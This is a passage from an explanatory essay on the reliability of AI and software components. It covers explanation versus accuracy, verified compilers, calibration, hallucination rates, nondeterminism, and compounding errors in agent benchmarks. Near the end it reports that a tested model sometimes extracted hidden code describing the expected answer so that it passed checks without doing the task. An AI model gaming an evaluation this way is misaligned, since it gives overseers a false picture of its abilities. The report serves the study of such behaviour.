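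None of the AIs in Ploug and colleagues' survey performed worse than a physician. A feature's weight in such a survey depends on how much it varies among the options. Price, for example, hardly matters to someone choosing between cars that all cost about the same. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse AIs would probably have given performance more weight. Their result suggests that people value an explanation more than accuracy beyond a physician's, but it doesn't show that they would accept more mistakes than a physician makes to get one.

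Across seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain, Nussberger and colleagues found that participants considered explanations important, particularly for high-stakes decisions such as parole. In two of the studies, participants traded accuracy against explanation by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and its exact opposite. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which they had considered explanation most important.

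The lean was small, since the published statistics put the average answer only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. This is odd, because the slider ran between a perfect AI and a useless one. Many participants may have used it to show which quality they cared about more, without picturing a choice between two real systems. The researchers also warn that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made people value it more.

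The two sets of results are compatible if people first want an AI to be about as accurate as a human, and then prefer an explanation to further accuracy. Neither study tested this directly.

Preferences also vary with the setting and the people asked. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but considered explanation equally or more important in other settings. Ploug and colleagues cite a study in which industry experts choosing an AI to help maintain aircraft turbines gave performance 61% of the weight and explanation 20%.

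The review by Kuo and colleagues includes interviews with 20 clinicians at an American hospital that used an AI to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians were generally willing to trust the AI even though they didn't fully understand it.

### When explanations make people accept mistakes

An explanation can make people less likely to notice when an AI is wrong, even though it ought to help them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people work with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the joint accuracy of people and the AI.

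This may be because an explanation can describe how a system works without showing when it will fail. Checking the explanation may also take as long as doing the task unaided, so people may accept it without looking closely.

Many explanations are only approximations. HealthExec, a trade publication, summarises how the philosopher Boris Babic and colleagues distinguish interpretable models from "explainable" ones. An interpretable model makes decisions with a rule that people can read, while an "explainable" model uses an opaque calculation, and a simpler function that imitates its results serves as the explanation. If that function agrees with the model in 90% of cases, its explanation is false for the other 10%, which may include the mistakes that people most need to understand.

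*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make clinicians more accurate when they work with an AI. This can happen even if explanations also lead them to accept more of the AI's mistakes, because a clinician who is less accurate than the AI may gain more from accepting its correct answers than they lose from accepting its wrong ones.

### Whether a good record is enough

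If explanations can mislead, a system's tested record may be a better reason to rely on it. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues for this roughly as follows:

- Doctors often don't know why a treatment works, and their theories about its causes may be wrong.
- Careful tests can show that a treatment or a diagnostic system works without showing why.
- Where knowledge of causes is poor, tested accuracy is therefore a better guide than an explanation.

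*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that making an algorithm more transparent can't remove all of its opacity, because nobody can follow every step of a very large calculation. But if a process reliably gives correct results, people are justified in believing them, and they can establish that reliability without following each step. Reliability therefore justifies believing a diagnosis, but it doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do about it.

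In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. She also argued that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised measurements.

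These views lead to different advice when a case falls outside the record. Suppose a triage system has performed well on 10,000 patients with chest pain. A new patient takes a recently approved drug that slows the heartbeat, and none of the 10,000 took it. London, Durán and Jongsma could reasonably say that the record doesn't support relying on the system here, and that someone should test it on such patients. But every new patient differs from earlier ones in some way, and an opaque system doesn't help doctors tell which differences matter.

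If the system were instead a simple score that added three points for a fast heartbeat, a doctor who knew what the drug does could see that it might make this patient's score too low. But if the drug also dulled chest pain in a way nobody had discovered, the readable score could be just as misleading as the opaque system. An interpretable model can help doctors spot some of the gaps in its record, but they still need that record to know how often the model is wrong.

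There is little reason to choose an opaque model over an equally accurate interpretable one. The choice is harder when the interpretable model is less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that favouring it in medicine is a "lethal prejudice". Whether favouring it leads to more deaths depends partly on how many mistakes doctors catch. Suppose an opaque model errs on 5% of cases and an interpretable one on 6%. If doctors catch none of the opaque model's mistakes, the interpretable model is safer as long as they catch more than a sixth of its mistakes.

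A system that acts without a doctor loses this advantage unless someone else checks its decisions. Blackman reviews the medical debate and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Evidence about people like you

Even an accuracy record that covers the case may seem the wrong kind of evidence for a decision about one person. Philosophers of law call a similar problem the proof paradox. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and 50 of them paid. A spectator picked at random is 95% likely to have sneaked in, yet it seems wrong to convict him on that basis, while it seems acceptable to convict him on the word of a witness who says she saw him climb the fence, even if the chance of a mistake is the same.

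Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference between the witness's testimony and the attendance figures by asking what the court would have believed if the defendant had paid. The witness probably wouldn't have reported seeing him on the fence, so the court wouldn't have convicted him. But the attendance figures would have been almost identical, so a court that relied on them would still have convicted him. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher call a belief "sensitive" if the person would probably not have held it had it been false.

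This resembles the specificity of a medical test, not its sensitivity, because it concerns how a method treats the innocent. Convicting every spectator would be right 95% of the time but would clear none of the 50 who paid.

The same distinction appears outside court. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost. They do seem to know once they read the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint makes them just as likely to be wrong.

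Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should give up accuracy for the sake of sensitive beliefs. For their own children, they would prefer the legal system that convicted fewer innocent people. Their practical objection to statistical evidence is that it weakens the incentive to obey the law. If a court will convict every spectator at an event, whether or not they paid, people have little reason to buy a ticket.

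Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers a counterexample. Sarah is walking to the pub when she sees people sneaking into a stadium and joins them. The only evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70% of the spectators didn't pay. If she hadn't sneaked in, she would have been at the pub, and the court would not have convicted her. The court's belief in her guilt is therefore sensitive, but the evidence seems just as inadequate as before. Blome-Tillmann also objects that a false belief can never be sensitive, so if courts required sensitivity, no wrongful conviction could have met the standard of proof, however strong the misleading evidence. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, maintain that their account can deal with the counterexamples.

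Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, connects the paradox to people's unease about replacing judges with algorithms. Showing that something is true of many people like you seems very different from showing that it is true of you. Chiao doesn't think this intuition is decisive. A judge who refuses bail partly because the accused has no steady job is also generalising from other people, and may never have tested the generalisation.

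Automated decisions, like the evidence against the rodeo spectator, can differ in whether they depend on the facts of the individual case. A classifier that examines a photograph of a patient's mole would probably have given a different answer if the mole had been harmless. But a lending model that rejects everyone from one postcode would have rejected an applicant however reliably they repaid their debts. The two systems could have the same error rate, yet the applicant has a stronger complaint, because their own conduct could not have changed the decision. If the lending model is opaque, the applicant may never learn that the postcode was the reason.

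## The reliability that deterministic and probabilistic components can reach

A lending model with a rule that rejects everyone from one postcode makes mistakes even when it runs exactly as written, but someone could correct them by changing the rule. A component that learns from examples can also make mistakes while working as designed, but often nobody can remove them all. This difference largely determines how reliable each kind of component can become.

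### Where deterministic components go wrong

Suppose an insurer's program should pay any claim that a customer files within 30 days of a loss. It could go wrong in four ways:

- **Specification.** The policy promises 30 working days, but whoever wrote the requirements left out "working".
- **Code.** The programmer typed "less than 30" instead of "30 or less", so the program rejects claims filed on the 30th day.
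- **Input.** A clerk entered 3 December as 12 March.
- **Hardware.** One binary digit in the computer's memory flipped, which turned day 12 into day 44.

The first three failures recur whenever the same condition does. If 1% of claims arrive on the 30th day, the coding fault gives a wrong answer for exactly those claims, and gives it again if the program is rerun. It causes no errors in a batch without such claims. Once a programmer corrects the comparison, all of these errors disappear. A flipped digit, by contrast, usually occurs at random, so a second run would probably give the right answer.

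Even widely used and heavily tested programs contain coding faults. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues looked for faults in 11 compilers that translate code written in C, a language used in operating systems and pacemakers, into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs that each had only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. This method would miss a fault that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

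Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. All ten ordinary compilers crashed on valid programs and also produced wrong translations without warning. The commercial ones failed within a few hours of testing. One version of the popular compiler GCC mistranslated a short function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, so the function returned yes.

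The number of bugs in a compiler doesn't determine its error rate. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through ten versions of another compiler, LLVM, the share that came out wrong ranged from 7.5% in the worst version to about two in a million in the best. They couldn't tell how many bugs caused the failures in each version. A single bug could cause thousands of failures if many of the test programs triggered it, and programs that people write might trigger it far more or less often.

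### What a proof can guarantee

The eleventh compiler, CompCert, came with a mathematical proof that much of its translation process was correct. Producing such a proof is known as formal verification, and it has three steps:

1. Write a specification that states mathematically what the program must do.
2. Build a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on.
3. Prove that in this model the program meets the specification for every possible input, and have a proof-checking program confirm each step of the argument.

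The proof covers every input, which is its advantage over testing. A program that takes two 32-digit binary numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years.

However, a proof is only as reliable as the model it assumes. Suppose a program averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. In ordinary arithmetic, it is easy to prove that the result always lies between the two numbers. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, which can't hold anything above about 2.1 billion. If such a program averages 2 billion and 2 billion, the sum typically wraps round to a negative number, and the average is about −147 million. The program would still give this wrong answer if a valid proof had used a model that left out the size limit.

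Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in CompCert. Its model of one processor did not limit the size of a number that had to fit into 16 bits, and in two cases the compiler produced a number that was too large. The next program in the chain rejected those numbers, so no faulty translation got through. Six other bugs silently produced wrong translations. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the programmer's code, and the proof did not cover it. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the front end.

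By early 2011, the researchers had used about six years of processor time trying to make the newest version of the CompCert compiler produce a wrong translation, and they had not succeeded. They found no faults in its middle stage, which rewrites programs to run faster, although they had found faults in that stage of every other compiler they tested.

CompCert may still have had faults that the tests missed, since Csmith did not generate programs that used text strings or floating-point numbers (the usual way to store fractions), for example. But the faults that did turn up were outside the proof or in the model, which is what one would expect if the proof prevented faults in the parts it covered. Simplicity alone is unlikely to explain the result, because TCC, a much simpler compiler with no proof, had more bugs than GCC or LLVM.

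The tradeoff for this reliability was that CompCert lacked some useful features of C, and few compiler developers at the time had the skills to extend a proof.

A proof also covers only what somebody specified. CompCert would translate the insurer's "less than 30" into a program that rejects claims on the 30th day. If the insurer tried to prove its own program correct against the written requirements, it would find that mistake. But it would not find that the requirements omit the word "working", and the proof would not stop a clerk from entering the wrong date. Customers may therefore still get wrong decisions from a verified component with a coding-error rate of zero.

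### Errors that correct operation can't remove

If the insurer uses a learned component to read handwritten digits on claim forms, that component may have coding faults too, but it will also make errors from three other sources.

Some inputs are ambiguous. Imagine a hurried pen stroke that means 1 in 70% of cases and 7 in the other 30%. The best possible reader will call it a 1 every time and be wrong 30% of the time. In general, if a mark has two possible meanings and one of them has probability p, then

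lowest possible error rate for that mark = the smaller of p and 1 − p

The average of this figure over all inputs is the irreducible error, and training cannot bring the reader's error rate below it. If 2% of digits look like the hurried stroke and the rest are perfectly clear, the irreducible error is 0.02 × 30% = 0.6%.

An "irreducible" error is irreducible only with the inputs the component has, and more information might remove it. For example, if a form also gives a total, a reader unsure of a digit can check which one makes the sum come out right. Similarly, adding a blood test to an ECG allowed researchers to clear many more chest-pain patients than the ECG alone did.

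Limited training data is another source of error. Suppose a triage system's training data includes only five patients who took a certain drug, none of whom had an emergency. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true emergency rate among such patients could still be as high as 45%, so the data gives almost no indication of how risky the drug is. Unlike irreducible error, this kind shrinks as developers collect more examples.

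The third source is input unlike anything in the training data. Many digit readers must divide 100% of their confidence among the ten digits. If such a reader is shown a capital B, it might give 99% to 8, the closest match. The developers would have to add letters to the training data or give the reader a way to reject what it doesn't recognise, because more examples of digits wouldn't help.

### Measuring a component that will always make some errors

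Nobody can derive a learned component's error rate from its code, so developers estimate it by testing the component on held-out cases, which they don't use in training. A component could do well on the training cases just by memorising them. If a digit reader gets 30 of 1,000 held-out forms wrong, its error rate on similar forms is probably between 2% and 4%. If it gets 300 of 10,000 wrong, the range is narrower, from 2.7% to 3.3%.

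A component's confidence can show which answers to doubt, which an average error rate can't, but only if that confidence is well calibrated. This means that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Developers check calibration by grouping held-out cases by confidence and counting the mistakes in each group. The table shows a well-calibrated system that decides 10,000 claims.

| Confidence | Claims | Expected mistakes |
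| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 9,000 | 45 |
| 95% | 800 | 40 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 145 |

More than 40% of the mistakes are in the 200 claims (2%) with the lowest confidence. With the costs used earlier, the insurer should send a claim to its staff if the system has more than a 6% chance of being wrong, so it would send those 200. If the staff err on 4% of them, the total number of mistakes falls from 145 to 93.

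Now suppose the system is overconfident, and its "95%" answers are right only 88% of the time. The middle group then contains 96 mistakes instead of 40. The insurer should send those claims to its staff as well, but it can't tell this from the stated confidence.

A system can be well calibrated without being useful. If 5% of chest-pain patients have an emergency, a system that gives every patient a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help identify which patients have one. Calibration can also fail when the cases change. For example, a model that is well calibrated on digits may give a 99% chance that a B is an 8.

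### How often language models guess

A language model can avoid some errors by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this with 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the resulting figure the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

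The figures vary widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it did not answer correctly. Across all the questions, it gave wrong answers to somewhere between 12% and 21%. That range is implied by the scores of lower-ranked models and of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the only model that answered more questions correctly, at 79%.

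The next table shows what the published scores imply for four other models. Some figures are approximate because the scores are rounded, and the last column ignores partly right answers.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
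| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, so it has fewer left on which to guess. A model's rate can even rise because the model has improved. Suppose a model gets 48 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 42. Its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 52, or 19%. If it later answers 30 of the declined questions correctly, it still gives only 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 ÷ 22, or 45%.

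The last column is the most useful to someone who has just received an answer, but the harm a wrong answer does also matters when choosing a model. Compared with Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions. It is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. Claude Fable 5.2 might therefore be better for a pub quiz, but probably not for drug doses.

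How often a model guesses depends partly on the threshold for answering set by its developer or its settings, so the guessing rate isn't a fixed limit on the technology. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Two months later, it rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

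These figures apply to deliberately hard questions. For the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In everyday use, people probably ask many easier questions, so a smaller share of the answers may be wrong.

Memorised test questions don't seem to have distorted the results. Developers train language models on much of the internet, so a model may have seen the public questions before. But across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

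A test of factual recall is still weak evidence about other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### A random test that almost never fails

A component that uses random numbers can be reliable, though people often assume otherwise. One example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime. Cryptographic software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and trying every possible divisor would take far too long.

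To test an odd number n, the software does the following:

1. Subtract 1 from n, then halve the result until it is odd. For n = 9, this gives 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes three halvings.
2. Pick a random whole number from 1 to n − 1, raise it to the power of that odd number, and keep the remainder after dividing by n.
3. Square the remainder, again keeping only what is left after dividing by n, and repeat until there are as many remainders as there were halvings.
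4. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is n − 1, then n passes. Otherwise it is certainly not prime.

If the random choice for 9 is 2, the three remainders are 2, 4 and 7. None of them is 8 and the first isn't 1, so 9 is not prime. If the choice is 8, the first remainder is 8, so 9 wrongly passes. Of the eight possible choices, 9 passes only with 1 and 8.

A prime always passes. For any odd number that isn't prime, mathematicians have proved that at most a quarter of the possible choices let it pass. The software can repeat the test with fresh random choices, so after k rounds

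chance that a non-prime passes every round ≤ (1/4)^k

After 10 rounds, the chance is below one in a million, and after 15 it is below one in a billion. For most large numbers, it is much lower.

The base rate matters here too. Among odd numbers of about 300 digits, only about one in 345 is prime. If every non-prime had the full one-in-four chance of passing each round, about 86 non-primes would pass a single round for each prime. After 20 rounds, about one non-prime would remain for every three billion primes. By then, a coding fault or a poor source of random numbers is a more realistic worry than a non-prime passing every round by chance.

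Repeating the Miller–Rabin primality test makes its result more reliable, because the limit on its error holds for every non-prime and each round has a new chance of detecting that the number isn't prime. Asking a chatbot the same question 20 times doesn't make its answer similarly reliable. A language model that has learned a false date may repeat it in all 20 answers, because the error comes from its training, not from the random choice of words.

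### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Repeatability doesn't make a component reliable either, and language models aren't fully repeatable. Their answers to the same question still vary at a temperature of zero, even though that setting makes them always pick the word with the highest probability.

In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated the cause of nondeterminism in LLM inference and found that part of it is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's work, gives the example that adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

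Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the company's explanation that the variation comes mainly from changes in the number of requests reaching the server. Many engineers thought the order of additions changed because a chip's processing units finish at unpredictable times, but the company says a typical run of a language model seldom uses the kind of addition that depends on which unit finishes first.

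A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the chip divides up its sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Everything it writes afterwards may then change too, since each word depends on the ones before it.

The calculation can be deterministic even though the user gets varying answers, because each answer depends partly on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control.

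Engineers can remove the variation by making the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slowed SGLang by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The software can also make random word choices repeatable by generating its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, since the same seed produces the same choices.

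Removing the variation between runs does not make a model's answers more accurate. Suppose a model scores "hospital" and "home" almost equally for 100 patients with an emergency, and rounding differences make it answer "home" for about half of them on any given day. It misses about 50 emergencies. If engineers remove the variation, it will probably still miss about 50, but they will be the same patients every time.

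Making a model's output repeatable may remove a useful warning for users. A nurse would know to examine the patient if the model gave two different answers to the same question, but may feel reassured if it gives the same wrong answer twice. Repeatability still helps engineers, who can rerun a failure and study it. To keep the warning, they could run the model with several seeds and check whether the answers agree.

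### When nobody can write the rule

A deterministic rule can have an error rate of zero, and the usual reason to use anything else is that the rule doesn't cover every case. Suppose an insurer can write a rule that decides 90% of claims without error and passes the other 10% to staff. With the earlier costs, running the rule costs 1 per claim and each claim passed to staff costs 60, including the cost of staff mistakes. The average is 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 7 per claim. A learned component that decides every claim with a 2% error rate would cost 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21 per claim.

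The rule is cheaper when it covers more than two thirds of claims. If it covered only half, the average cost would be 31, and the learned component would be the better choice despite its errors. This assumes that the rule correctly flags the claims it doesn't cover, and that staff do as well on those claims as on others.

For some tasks, a useful rule would cover almost no cases. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point, so a rule for recognising cancerous moles would have to specify which grids show cancer. Dermatologists can describe warning signs such as an irregular border, but they can't define "irregular" precisely enough to cover every skin colour, camera angle and stray hair. For such tasks, the practical choice is between a learned component and no automation.

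The developers of a learned component have no specification, only photographs that experts have labelled, sometimes wrongly. Formal verification doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a specification. Engineers can sometimes prove a narrower property, such as that slightly brightening a particular photograph will never change the classifier's output. That rules out one kind of erratic behaviour but doesn't show that the classifier is accurate, since one that labelled every mole harmless would also have this property.

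## How errors add up when components are combined

Most automated decisions pass through several components. An insurer's system might use a machine-learning model to read a claim form, look up the policy in a database, apply written rules about deadlines and limits, and have a language model draft the reply. The customer gets the right outcome only if every step works or a later step catches the mistake.

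### Success over many steps

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, so

chance that all n steps succeed = p^n

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Replacing some steps with ordinary code makes the chain more reliable, because a deterministic component with no relevant faults never makes the chain fail. If code handles 80 of 100 steps and each of the other 20 still succeeds 99% of the time, the chain succeeds 82% of the time instead of 37%.

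The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Neither assumption holds for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions. An agent often gets an error message when an action fails, and can try again. If it corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, a step with a 99% success rate effectively has a 99.9% success rate, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

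Errors also cluster, so two agents with the same accuracy per step can finish very different shares of their jobs. Suppose two agents each get 95% of steps right on 20-step jobs. One fails at random steps, so it finishes 36% of its jobs. The other finishes 95%, because all its errors fall in the 5% of jobs where it gets every step wrong.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 language models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in simulated business software, such as renewing an expired login to fetch a reading. The models completed 93% of single tasks and 74% of 20-task chains, while independent errors would have led to only 41%. (Including the chains that no model ever passed lowers the 74% to 61%.)

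Part of this gap comes from the grading, which checked only a chain's final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Successful runs on the longest chains made a median of 14 calls to the software, so agents may not have done all 20 tasks. Clustering probably explains the rest, since a model that handled the early tasks in one simulated company tended to handle the later ones. Wan and colleagues don't estimate how much each explanation contributes.

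In other work, the simple formula comes close to the measured result. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had agents fill in the spreadsheets that junior auditors use to check a company's accounts, and graded each spreadsheet on about ten criteria. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the criteria but got everything right in only 69% of spreadsheets. If it had a 96% chance of meeting each of ten criteria independently, it would get everything right in about 65%.

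### Once, every time, or at least once

A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that it succeeds on at least one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved fewer than half of the paper's simulated customer-service tasks. It solved fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

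Agents have improved a great deal since, but the gap between passing one attempt and passing every attempt remains. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts on the audit tasks, but passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 66% and 31%. The top score Artificial Analysis lists for τ³-Banking, a harder customer-service test from the same family as τ-bench, is 51.3%.

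Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 audit tasks, none on six, and some on the other 19. If it had a 69% chance of passing each attempt on every task, it would pass all eight only 5% of the time. An audit firm that could identify the first group in advance could delegate those 20 tasks with much more confidence than the 69% average suggests.

Allowing repeated attempts can also hide large differences between models. Across the 19 models in Wan and colleagues' study, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts ranged only from 85% to 92%, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. Trying five times is useful if something can pick out the right attempt and the wrong ones do no harm, but when an agent pays the wrong customer, trying again doesn't undo the payment.

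Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from ability. They run each task five times and calculate

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on four of five attempts at a task scores 0.36 on that task. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five or fails on all five, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent performs well. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents continue, change course or stop when they should, one model failed all three attempts at each of the 18 tasks that required a change of course.

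Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that time, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and well-judged confidence improved only a little. The score rose moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on general research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

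### How long a task an agent can finish

The research organisation METR measures agents by the length of task they can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% horizon of two hours means that an agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than the expert. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data:

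| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

As of October 2026, the data didn't cover newer models, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

If an agent had a constant chance of failing per hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, since three stretches at 80% succeed together about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The 80% horizons in the table are only about a sixth to a tenth of the 50% horizons, so length can't be the only thing that makes tasks hard, and agents must fail some short ones too. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours, but on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed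 on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short. If the failure rate were constant, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. The real figure is probably shorter, because the 80% horizons fall far below what a constant failure rate would imply.

### A checker behind a generator

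Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. When it is, a system can use a probabilistic component to propose answers and a deterministic one to reject wrong ones.

In 2026, AI systems found long mathematical proofs that the proof checker Lean verified. Someone writes the statement to be proved in Lean's formal language, and the AI writes a proof in the same language. A small core program then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps, and Lean rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Readers need to trust only the checker and the statement, not the AI, and they don't need to know how many of its attempts failed.

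Someone still has to read the statement carefully. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because natural numbers can't be negative. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no withdrawal can overdraw an account, and states that the balance minus the withdrawal is never below zero. If both amounts are natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof even though customers can still overdraw.

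Few checkers are as strict as Lean. If a generator is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p) × f ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

A weak generator needs an extremely strict checker. A generator that is right only 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average to produce a right answer, but with a perfect checker, every accepted answer is right. If the checker lets through 1% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. With the same checker and a generator that is right 90% of the time, only about 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong.

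A language model can also do the checking, but then the checker is probabilistic too. Huang and colleagues gave agents completed audit spreadsheets to review and correct. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share of spreadsheets with no detected errors from 29% to 62%. This was no better than the 69% it achieved when it filled in the spreadsheets itself, and the agents' reviews made some spreadsheets worse.

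### What a check can't express

The insurer can write rules that reject a claim if its items don't add up to the total or the loss happened before the policy began. These rules will catch many misread digits and dates. They can't catch the error when a learned component mistakes ordinary wear in a photograph for storm damage, because both answers are valid entries and nobody can write the difference as a rule. If the system makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and ten of them break a rule, the rules can reduce the error rate from 3% to 2% at best.

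Audits have the same problem. In Huang and colleagues' test, some agents confirmed customers' payments against a report prepared by the audited company when they should have used a bank statement. This mistake would pass a rule that requires two figures to match. Huang and colleagues also warn that a spreadsheet may pass all their checks and still contain errors elsewhere.

In Wan and colleagues' 20-task chains, 77% of failed runs left the software in the right state but reported a wrong or incomplete answer. A checker that examined only the state would have passed those runs. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the simulated companies, so 77% isn't a good estimate of how common the problem is elsewhere.

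An agent may also find a way to pass the check without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these runs as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. Developers can close a loophole with better rules, but they have to find it first. Wan and colleagues' grader had already passed automated tests when a reviewer found six ways to fool it.

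### Declining to answer

A system's coverage is the share of cases it still answers when it passes doubtful ones to a person. The next table applies three confidence limits to the well-calibrated system from the previous section, which decides 10,000 claims. As before, staff err on 4% of the claims they receive, a mistake costs 1,000, staff time costs 20 per claim, and the system costs 1 per claim.

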